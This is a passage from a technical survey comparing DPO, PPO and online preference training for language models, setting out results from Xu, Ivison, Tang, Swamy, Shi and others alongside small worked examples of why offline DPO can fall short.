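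The dialogue experiment compared DPO with a substitute for PPO. The team trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and found a public PPO model for comparison, but no prompt or temperature they tried made that model better than the base Pythia model. Instead, they generated 128 responses to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. DPO did about as well or better. This is a fair test of DPO against selection by a reward model, but it doesn't show how a working PPO run would have done.

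### A better-tuned PPO

OpenAI and Anthropic had used PPO for ChatGPT and Claude, but DPO models were leading academic benchmarks. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether DPO models led because academic PPO runs were performing worse than PPO can.

One experiment trained Llama 2 7B with DPO and with PPO on the same Anthropic dialogue data. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 100 test prompts, judging each pair in both orders. Verdicts that changed with the order counted as ties. PPO won 42 comparisons and DPO 30, with 28 ties. If the methods were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five. However, two other measurements also favored PPO. Human raters preferred it by 45% to 29%, and a separate reward model, not used in training, gave PPO an average score of 0.718, DPO 0.611 and the SFT model 0.532.

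Xu and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, a form of online DPO that refreshes the preference pairs in rounds. They used a learned reward model to label the pairs. This raised the average score to 0.678, closing more than half of the gap to PPO. On a separate safety dataset, iterative DPO matched PPO's safety rate but gave less helpful answers.

The gaps were much wider in programming. CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems, each with public and hidden tests. For each problem, the team sampled 1,000 programs from a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model, ran them on the public tests, and submitted ten to the hidden tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, DPO 0.0%, iterative DPO 3.2% and PPO 22.4%.

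In this experiment, PPO used the actual test results for programs the model had just written. DPO used correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, so the model got no feedback on its own attempts. After one pass through the data, the DPO model produced mostly meaningless code fragments.

The fall from 15.2% to zero means training destroyed an ability the model already had. This is good evidence that DPO can fail badly on off-policy code. It is weak evidence of how well DPO can do, because the team varied the batch size but kept the learning rate at one millionth, twice the value that Ivison and colleagues found best in their own DPO runs. A lower rate might have preserved more of the model's skill.

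The iterative DPO results are harder to attribute to unequal information. On APPS, another set of programming problems, the team sampled five programs per problem from the model and labelled them by running the tests. If all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. Even with these labels, iterative DPO did worse than the SFT model, solving 34.2% of the introductory problems within five attempts, against 38.6% for SFT and 44.4% for PPO. However, PPO got far more feedback, because it went through the problems up to 16 times and wrote new programs each time.

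### How much PPO depends on its settings

PPO's lead in programming also depended on three changes to the basic algorithm, which Xu and colleagues added one at a time. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it, and the APPS columns give the share of problems solved within five attempts.

| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
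| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Basic PPO cut the model's score on introductory APPS programming problems by more than half. Adding advantage normalization recovered nearly all of the loss. This method subtracts the batch average from every advantage and divides by the standard deviation, so the size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the rewards. The reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other.

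Larger batches average the gradient over more programs. This helps most when successes are rare, since a small batch of hard problems may contain hardly any passing programs. The last change makes the reference model a moving average of the policy's weights, so it slowly follows the policy. The KL penalty then no longer ties the policy to the original SFT model, a constraint that Xu and colleagues thought could limit its performance on difficult tasks.

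In introductory programming, iterative DPO scored 34.2% and basic PPO scored 18.0%, but PPO came out ahead with the three changes. In dialogue, the same changes hardly mattered, and even basic PPO scored well above DPO. A weak PPO baseline can therefore change which method appears better on one task but not on another.

### Comparisons on identical preference data

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO using the same preference pairs. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and trained it with each method on each of five datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs each. For PPO, they trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the same pairs and generated rollouts from the same prompts. They then tested the models on eleven benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

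PPO had the higher average on every dataset. The last three columns give PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
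| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

PPO outscored DPO by an average of 0.7 points, a small but statistically significant difference. It was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. The two methods scored almost the same in factual knowledge and instruction following.

Nearly all of PPO's average safety advantage comes from one of the five datasets, Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by users of a public chatbot website. Both methods made the model less safe on that data, DPO more so than PPO. On three of the other four datasets, DPO scored slightly higher on safety.

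PPO's coding advantage is more consistent, but it partly reflects losses under DPO. The SFT model scored 45.1 in coding, while over the five datasets DPO averaged 43.5 and PPO 46.4. DPO's 1.6-point drop from the SFT score therefore accounts for more than half of PPO's 2.9-point lead.

The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, improved on the SFT model by more than 8 points in both instruction following and truthfulness. Choosing UltraFeedback's winning responses by the average of separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, instead of by one overall rating, raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain as large as PPO's average lead over DPO.

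Early tests for Tülu 3, a successor to the model in these experiments, found no advantage for PPO. Training used UltraFeedback and started from an SFT checkpoint with an average score of 55.7. DPO scored 55.2, and PPO scored 54.5 or 55.5 depending on its KL coefficient, so neither improved on the starting point.

The only method that did was length-normalized DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. Its scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 as the developers varied the learning rate, beta and the number of passes through the data. That range is far larger than any average difference between DPO and PPO in the experiments above. The developers tried six settings of length-normalized DPO and only one of standard DPO, so some of its advantage may come from extra tuning.

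A larger test of DPO variants supports that suspicion. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports 100 training runs covering 20 variants under identical conditions. None of the variants was significantly better than the original DPO when the threshold for significance was tightened to account for the number of comparisons.

Later in the project, the Tülu 3 developers compared DPO and PPO more closely. They trained a reward model on the preference data they were using for DPO, took the prompts from the same data, and tried several KL coefficients and warm-up schedules. PPO's average score stayed slightly below DPO's. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and a DPO run about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time.

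The developers trained only one reward model, did not try to improve it, and thought more tuning might well raise PPO's score. Because their resources were limited, they chose DPO for preference training and kept PPO mainly for a later stage with verifiable rewards. A team making its first serious attempt at PPO can expect a result like theirs, while Xu and colleagues' result is closer to what PPO can do after careful work.

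### Comparisons from 2026

In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on reducing social bias. They used about 21,000 prompts and Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with no earlier preference training. For DPO, they used IPO, a variant that limits how far training can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. PPO and GRPO used the prompts and a small reward model that scored text for bias.

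The BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts benchmarks measure the toxicity of a model's text, so lower scores are better. The BBQ score is the share of ambiguous questions where the model correctly answers that the text doesn't contain enough information.

| Benchmark | Base model | DPO (IPO) | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 |
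| BBQ | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |

DPO reduced toxicity more than PPO, while PPO did better on BBQ. GRPO had the best score on all three measures. Reddy and colleagues attribute PPO's weaker results to its value model, whose error fell only from 0.251 to 0.213 during training. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no value model, but its advantage depended on group size. With groups of two responses instead of four, GRPO's BOLD score was 0.0243, slightly worse than DPO's.

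PPO's lead over DPO on BBQ may partly reflect how the experiment was set up. The reward model was trained partly on sentences from BBQ, which gave PPO and GRPO information about the benchmark that DPO lacked. All methods also used the same learning rate, which may suit one better than another. The experiment gives stronger evidence that online training doesn't require PPO than it does for any ranking of PPO and DPO.

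The case for offline training is strongest where every rollout costs money. A research agent answers a question by searching the web, reading pages and searching again, often more than ten times. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent using only SFT and DPO, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For the DPO stage, the SFT model made several attempts at each question and another language model scored them. The researchers then paired the best two attempts with the worst two, which gave about 21,000 preference pairs.

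DPO improved on the SFT model by 1.0 to 3.9 points on all six benchmarks. The table compares the agent with WebExplorer-8B, a model of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
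| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks. OffSeeker also scored slightly higher on BrowseComp-ZH than WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained online. So offline training can produce a competitive agent, as Zhou and colleagues argue.

OffSeeker's results don't show that DPO can replace online training, because most of its performance was already there after SFT on 33,000 worked examples, and the rival agents had different data and starting models. The gain from SFT to the final model is a better guide to what online training adds. Reinforcement learning raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2's score on BrowseComp-ZH from 28.3 to 44.1, while DPO raised OffSeeker's by 2.4 points. However, online training doesn't always help that much, and the score of another agent, DeepDive-9B, fell from 15.7 to 15.1.

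Zhou and colleagues' main argument is about cost. In a pilot with GRPO, 50 training steps used about $350 of web searches, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They put the search cost of their own offline training at zero, but this leaves out the searches needed to create the data. At their assumed rates of 15 searches per question and $1 per thousand searches, 33,000 examples would cost about $500. Offline training still has an advantage because a team can reuse the data in later runs and share it, as Zhou and colleagues did.

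### Why the results differ

Three of these experiments used Anthropic's dialogue data, with different outcomes. Rafailov and colleagues could not get good answers from a public PPO model. Xu and colleagues found PPO clearly better than DPO, while Ivison and colleagues measured average scores of 57.9 for PPO and 57.8 for DPO. The data alone cannot explain these differences. Xu and colleagues trained their own PPO model and had GPT-4 and people judge conversations like those in the dataset. Ivison and colleagues used only part of the data, and many of their benchmarks tested other skills, such as mathematics and coding.

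PPO's sensitivity to its settings partly explains this, and settings that work well in one project do not reliably work in another. Xu and colleagues got their best programming results with batches of 512 and up to 16 passes through the prompts. Ivison and colleagues used batches of 64 and a single pass, because training longer did not improve results and sometimes made the run collapse.

The reward can also add information that the preference pairs lack, such as test results in programming. A learned reward model can do this too. When Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same pairs, PPO's score on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) rose from 53% to 58%. Having the model generate responses to GSM8K's training problems during PPO raised the score to 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. Standard DPO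 has no way to learn from a larger reward model's scores or from unlabelled prompts.

These additions do not reliably help. The larger reward model raised the average over all benchmarks by only 0.6 points. In a separate run on Llama 3 8B, PPO with a large reward model scored 65.8, against 64.1 for DPO. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to that PPO run cut the score to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

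Results also depend on the task. PPO's clearest gains came in programming and reasoning, where Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were much more likely to write out their steps before answering. Rankings can also depend on which benchmark developers use to decide when to stop training. In a PPO run of three passes through the prompts, the score on AlpacaEval 2, which is judged by GPT-4, kept rising. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked after one pass, and performance on checkable instructions peaked after half a pass.

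Model size can change the ranking too. In Xu and colleagues' tests on introductory APPS problems, PPO was 0.6 points below the SFT model at 7 billion parameters, 2.7 points above it at 13 billion and 5.8 above it at 34 billion. Iterative DPO was below the SFT model at every size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* found that SGRPO, a version of GRPO, beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters, but the ranking of algorithms reversed between 3 and 7 billion. A result at one size is therefore weak evidence about results at another. The largest policy in these direct comparisons of DPO and PPO had 34 billion parameters, while the model for which Meta chose DPO had 405 billion.

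The main comparisons gave both methods the same labels or prompts, but not the same amount of compute. PPO took about nine times as long as DPO in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, and the gap in machine time was even larger for Tülu 3. A team with a fixed budget could use the difference to try more DPO settings or collect new preference pairs from the current model. Both substantially changed the scores above, so PPO's 0.7-point lead on equal data might disappear if both methods had the same budget.

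## Why online training can do better with the same preference labels

Online training sometimes does better because it has more information than DPO. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, PPO ran each new program against real tests. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) describes a similar case in protein structure prediction. With 1,000 scores from an outside evaluator, online DPO reached an average structural similarity of 0.708 out of a maximum of 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57. The online version could have its latest outputs scored, so the two versions learned from different labels.

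The advantage of online training is harder to explain when the reward model learns from the same preference pairs as DPO. People label the pairs once, and everything after that is computation. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, computation on a dataset cannot add information about where the data came from. Swamy and colleagues point out that the reward model can therefore lose some of the information in the labels but cannot add to it, and that rollouts contain no new human judgements.

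Even so, online training often does better. The theorem limits what any method could learn from the labels, but DPO may fall further short of that limit than online training does.

### Five explanations tested

The most systematic search for the cause is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, by Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024). They tested five explanations in a setting where they controlled the labels. To stand in for human raters, they trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters, which takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer. They then used it to relabel the pairs in four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and votes from Chatbot Arena.

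For offline training, a 770-million-parameter policy learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For online training, a second preference model of the same size learned from those pairs and then judged new responses that the policy wrote during training. Both versions used IPO, a close relative of DPO. Tang and colleagues left out PPO because it isn't clear how to run it on a fixed dataset, and because its value model would have complicated the comparison. Their results therefore concern the effect of where the responses come from and don't measure what PPO's own update adds.

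Tang and colleagues used the golden model to compare each policy's responses with those of a strong fixed baseline, then plotted the win rate against KL divergence from the SFT model. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, which is the usual pattern of over-optimization. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at equal KL divergence. The gap was widest on summarization and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the gap, since the team tried several learning rates, regularization strengths and run lengths for them but used one setting for the online runs. However, online training used more compute, and comparing policies at equal KL divergence doesn't correct for that.

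Better coverage does not seem to explain most of the gap between online and offline training. To test this, the researchers saved the pairs from an online run, with the smaller preference model's labels, and trained a new policy on them offline. The run had 4,000 steps with 32 pairs per step, which produced 128,000 pairs from a policy that kept changing. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected, because the same starting model saw the same batches. When the researchers shuffled the pairs and trained again, most of the gap remained, even though the responses and labels were the same. Chatbot Arena was a partial exception, where the shuffled data came much closer to the online result.

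Shuffling changes only when the policy sees each pair. In the online run, the policy always trains on two responses that it could plausibly write at that moment. After shuffling, it may get pairs from the end of the run early in training, and pairs full of mistakes it no longer makes late in training. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses need to be recent but don't have to come from the latest policy. The preference model's labels alone can't explain the online run's advantage, because the shuffled data had the same labels.

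Poor responses in the original datasets could also hold offline training back. To test this, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the golden model label them. Offline training on these much better responses improved only slightly on the SFT model. In theory, it should have improved on the policy that wrote the data, and they suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the data covers every possible response. Every pair compares two strong responses, so the data never shows a strong response beside the kind that the SFT model writes. A policy starting from that model probably needs that comparison.

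Another possible explanation is that the offline policies judged responses less accurately than the smaller preference model. The preference model ranked 70–90% of its training pairs correctly, while the implicit rewards of the offline policies peaked at about 70%. Part of this difference may come from the preference model's ability to read both responses together. But among the offline runs, accuracy on the original pairs barely correlated with win rate, and the online policies wrote better responses despite ranking those pairs slightly worse than chance. Offline training also caused likelihood displacement, so a policy could rank a pair correctly without becoming more likely to write the preferred response.

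The preference model's accuracy still matters because the model labels the online run's data. Tang and colleagues expect that a larger preference model would raise the online peak further.

They also tried a loss that only applies SFT to the better response in each pair, without lowering the probability of the rejected one. Online training still did better than offline training except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did as well or slightly better. But with this loss, the shuffled online data matched online training, so the order of the data seems to matter most when the loss lowers the probability of rejected responses. A likely reason is that imitating a good response helps at any stage, while lowering the probability of a bad one helps mainly if the policy still generates it.

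The last explanation was model size. With policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, training on shuffled online data came much closer to matching online training on two of three tasks, which suggests that coverage explains more of the gap in larger models. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly as model size increased. The experiment can't show whether the gap would close in much larger models.

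Data close to the starting policy did help. Offline training worked better when each pair combined a response from the SFT model with one from the online policy after 800 steps than when it combined responses from the 800-step and 4,000-step policies. Both sets paired a weaker policy with a stronger one, but only the better set included responses from the starting model. The original datasets were hard to improve on for a similar reason. The SFT model had been trained to imitate both responses in every pair, so they were already close to its own.

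Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is essential. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why sampling helps, because the labels on the new responses come from a model trained on the old labels. Given a reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy without sampling, but the exact calculation requires summing over every possible response. In practice, a training run needs samples to find the responses that matter.

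### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training, using the DPO loss for both. They used Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same human preference pairs. For the online version, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst to form a new pair.

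Both versions took the same number of training steps with the same hyperparameters. The online version's win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, was 10–12 points higher across the dataset sizes tested. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the human pairs. The new summaries came from one round of sampling, so the gain didn't depend on generating them continuously.

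Their explanation is that judging a response can be easier to learn than writing one, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. They illustrate it with a maze. A reward model only has to check that a route reaches the goal without crossing a wall, which it can learn from a wide mixture of good and bad routes. A policy has to choose the correct direction in every cell, so its training data must cover every cell. Once the reward model has learned the rule, the policy can try many routes and learn from their scores without any more human labels.

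When the reward model and the policy are the same size, there are as many possible reward functions as possible policies, so counting them doesn't favor either method. The argument therefore depends on another assumption. Swamy and colleagues assume that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions. Under that assumption, reward-model training finds a simple rule, and online training searches only for policies that do well under it. DPO has to search among all policies, including many that no simple reward would produce.

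DPO's implicit reward can't easily use the same shortcut because it is a sum over tokens, and the probability of each token has to reflect everything that might follow it. Shi and colleagues give a formula for this. In a two-token response with beta at 1, the best policy's probability for each first token is its reference probability times the average of $e^r$ over the reference model's possible second tokens, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

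Suppose that after first token A, the reference model writes an excellent ending with reward 2 in 10% of cases and a useless one with reward 0 in the rest. After B, endings with rewards 1 and 0 are equally likely. The factors are

$$A:\; 0.1\,e^{2} + 0.9\,e^{0} = 1.64, \qquad B:\; 0.5\,e^{1} + 0.5\,e^{0} = 1.86$$

The best policy therefore shifts towards B, although the best response starts with A. If the reference model wrote the excellent ending 30% of the time, A's factor would be 2.92 and the policy would shift towards A instead. The four rewards are the same in both cases, and a reward model has to learn only those. A DPO policy has to learn a target that also depends on how likely the reference model is to write each ending.

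Shi and colleagues prove that this can make DPO need more data. In their example, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, the reward model's error shrinks roughly as $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks as $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants. The proof covers two-token responses and a reward model that knows how many features matter and searches every combination of that many features, which is impractical at scale. For a more practical estimator, the proven bound is too weak to guarantee an advantage.

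Their experiment is closer to ordinary practice. They trained GPT-2-Large either as a reward model or with DPO, using between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset. Both fitted at least 85% of the training pairs, but the reward model learned the preferences better when data was scarce.

If the gap exists because judging is easier than writing, it should disappear when judging is no easier. Swamy and colleagues tested this first by cutting the summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler. Online DPO then improved on offline DPO by only about one percentage point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. To predict this score exactly, a reward model would have to memorize the human summaries, and it could then copy them out. In this test, online DPO did not improve on offline DPO.

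Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. A two-word summary gives the policy little room to move away from its training data, so the gap should also be small if on-policy data is important, as Tang and colleagues emphasize. A reward model that can't learn ROUGE-L well will label new summaries badly, so online training would fail under almost any theory. There is more direct evidence from choosing the best of several summaries, where a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one the same size as the policy. This suggests that judging these summaries is a fairly simple task.

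*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implicit reward can rank responses accurately even when the policy can't write correct ones. This counters an extension of the argument by some researchers, who suggested that the implicit reward ranks responses poorly because the policy must also learn to write them. The experiment used a puzzle in which a correct answer is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but generally hard to find. After training on preference pairs, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the policy never produced a correct route.

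This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much training changes an answer's probability. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to one in 100 million, its implicit reward at a beta of 0.1 rises by 0.23. That can be enough to rank the answer first, but the policy will still almost never generate it. The experiment weakens one explanation for why implicit rewards rank answers poorly. It is also an extreme example of what Tang and colleagues observed, since a policy can fit its preference pairs almost perfectly without learning anything useful about generating answers.

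Razin and colleagues think implicit rewards often rank responses less accurately than ordinary reward models because they depend too much on exact wording. Raising the implicit reward of one response may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal representation of the response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. In tests with six language models trained on UltraFeedback, ordinary reward models usually did better on familiar kinds of response and on paraphrases and translations. On mathematics and code, which were new to both, implicit rewards did as well or better.

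In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), an ordinary reward model matched the true preference probabilities more closely than DPO's implicit reward, even with the same starting model and training settings. Iterative DPO also beat offline DPO at every model size tested. The paper proposes passing the reward model's estimates to the policy during offline training. Tang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because training on their shuffled data, which carried a preference model's labels, still failed to match online training on most datasets. Easier judging explains where better labels can come from, but not why the order of the pairs should matter.

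### When a model cannot fit the preferences

The relative frequency of different pairs may help explain the effect of order. Gopalan and colleagues argue that DPO is a misspecified estimator, meaning that it looks for the answer in a family of functions that may not contain it. If the policy can express the true reward, DPO finds it given enough data. Otherwise, DPO finds the closest reward that the policy can express by minimizing

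$$\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y')\,\|\,p_\theta(y\succ y')\big)$$

Here $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares two responses, $p^*$ is the true preference probability, and $p_\theta$ is the probability according to the implicit reward. Common pairs get more weight, so DPO fits them well even when that means fitting rare pairs worse. If the policy were flexible enough to fit every pair, the counts wouldn't matter.

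In the earlier example with rewards 2, 3 and 1, DPO moved away from the best response because most pairs compared the other two. If most pairs compare the first two responses instead, DPO moves towards the best one. In both cases, the true preferences are the same and the reference model gives each response a one-in-three chance. So even good coverage doesn't guarantee that DPO will move towards the best response when the policy can't fit all the preferences.

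RLHF has a similar weakness if its reward model is too limited. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods under unlimited data and exact optimization, with these results:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy cannot | RLHF does at least as well | Either method can win |

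A small example shows how RLHF can do better than DPO. Responses A and B both have a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. The policy starts with equal probabilities for all three and has one adjustable parameter. Moving the parameter in one direction raises A's probability relative to C's and lowers B's relative to C's by the same factor, and moving it in the other direction does the reverse. In DPO's training data, A and B are equally preferred, and both are preferred to C. Any change that improves the fit to one of the comparisons with C worsens the fit to the other, so DPO leaves the policy at its starting point, where it produces C a third of the time.

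RLHF can use the rewards to make a better compromise. Suppose it moves the parameter until A has a probability of 86.7%, B 1.6% and C 11.7%. The policy now misrepresents the preference between A and B, but its average reward has risen from 0.67 to 0.88. With beta at 0.1, this gain easily outweighs the KL penalty.

DPO does better if the limitation applies to the reward model instead. Suppose the policy is fully flexible, but the reward model must place C's reward halfway between those of A and B. Since the labels rate A and B equally, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. Equal rewards give reinforcement learning no signal for changing the policy, while DPO can learn to avoid C directly from the labels.

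Generating new responses doesn't always fix DPO. In the example where RLHF does better, Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO also stays at the starting point, even with a sampling scheme designed to improve it. But online DPO does help if the rewards of A, B and C are 24, 12 and 0, and the reward model has the same limitation as the policy. Offline DPO then has to compromise between making A likely and ranking B above C. It gives A a probability of about 59%, as does RLHF. Online DPO gives A 87%, the highest probability possible for this policy.

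Both versions of DPO use the true preference probability for every pair, so the online version has no extra information about preferences. It differs in how often it trains on each pair. As A becomes more common in the policy's responses, comparisons between B and C become rare, and fitting them no longer lowers A's probability much.

The same process could explain much of Tang and colleagues' shuffling result. Online training keeps shifting its pairs towards the responses the policy currently produces, while shuffled data has the same average mixture throughout. Training would then force different trade-offs on a policy with limited capacity in each case. A larger policy would need fewer trade-offs, which fits the finding that the gap between shuffled and online training narrows as policies get larger. No experiment here tests this account directly, and it would need to explain why shuffling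 did little harm on Chatbot Arena.

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO improved on mathematics when they gave it a larger reward model trained on the same pairs, which also fits the analysis of reward and policy limits. The analysis is less convincing for Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment experiment. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win there to a weak reward model, but DPO also beat the PPO runs that used the true reward.

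Some of the problem may be fixable without online training. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for each response in the dataset. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent, and a penalty keeps them from changing the direction in which RLHF would move the policy. After offline training of Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, AuxDPO scored 39.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.1% for DPO and 25.4% for the original model. The theory assumes a beta large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. The experiments had no online baseline, so they don't show how much of the gap to online training AuxDPO can close.

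## Matching the preference data to the model

DPO trains only on the responses in its dataset, so the results depend on how well the dataset matches the model. A mismatch can arise in three ways. In source shift, another model generated the responses. In policy drift, the policy moves away from its data during training, even if it generated those responses itself at the start. In prompt shift, the training prompts differ from those the model will receive in use.

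Source shift can ruin a run from the first steps. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) trained small "student" models on rollouts saved from a larger model's GRPO run. They paired correct with incorrect answers to mathematics and programming problems. DPO on these pairs improved the stronger students but collapsed for those that gave the preferred responses the lowest probability.

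This is partly because of how a language model converts token scores to probabilities. Slightly raising the score of a token with probability $p$ raises its log-probability at a rate of $1-p$, which is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01. The log-probabilities of responses full of unlikely tokens therefore change a lot in each update. As Tiwari and colleagues explain, the log-ratios can become so large in the first steps that the sigmoid saturates, and learning stalls before the model can properly distinguish good responses from bad ones.

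Policy drift weakens the restraint that beta is supposed to provide. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show this by expanding the loss around a margin $m$ of zero:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m) \;\approx\; \log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta m}{2} \;+\; \frac{\beta^2 m^2}{8}$$

The middle term favours a wider margin, and the squared term pulls the policy back towards the reference model. When both responses in every pair come from the current policy, the squared term's average gradient points the same way as the gradient of the KL divergence, so the term works as a KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, this is only true near the start of training. Later, part of the gradient lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and that probability can go to unlabelled responses. In an example with four possible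 responses, the two gradients nearly agreed when beta was high, but they separated quickly as beta fell and could point in opposite directions at low values.

The harm from prompt shift varies a lot between models. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained two models on a preference dataset of only programming tasks. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 57.9 to 70.7 on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, but fell from 55.0 to 45.1 on a set of school science questions. A Qwen model of similar size improved about as much in coding and lost less than 3 points on any other benchmark.

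Other prompt shifts do little damage. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model with DPO on its own responses in seven European languages. The model's average scores still rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the preference data.

### One pair and three responses

A small example shows why DPO is vulnerable to these problems. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset contains one pair, in which a rater preferred the first response to the second, and nobody has rated the third.

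| Policy | First | Second | Third | Margin | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| Policy B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| RLHF optimum | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 1.10 | 0.12 |

Policies A and B both make the first response three times as likely as the second, so they have the same margin and the same DPO loss. But policy B writes the unrated response 80% of the time, and the loss is the same whether that response is good or gibberish.

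In the last row, a reward model scores all three responses. If beta is 0.1 and the first response scores 0.11 above the second, with the third halfway between them, the best policy under the KL-regularized objective leaves the third response at about its original probability.

This protection depends on the reward model scoring the third response accurately. If it wrongly scores that response 0.32 above the first, the optimum is exactly policy B. Even then, PPO has some advantages. The KL penalty counts the third response, and the policy will start generating it in rollouts, where a developer can read it and send it to a rater. In offline DPO, nobody sees the response until someone samples from the model.

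Xu and colleagues proved a theorem about this weakness. It compares the policies that minimize the DPO loss with the policies that come from fitting a reward model to the same data and then optimizing against it exactly. Every policy of the second kind also minimizes the DPO loss, but RLHF cannot produce some of the policies that minimize the DPO loss.

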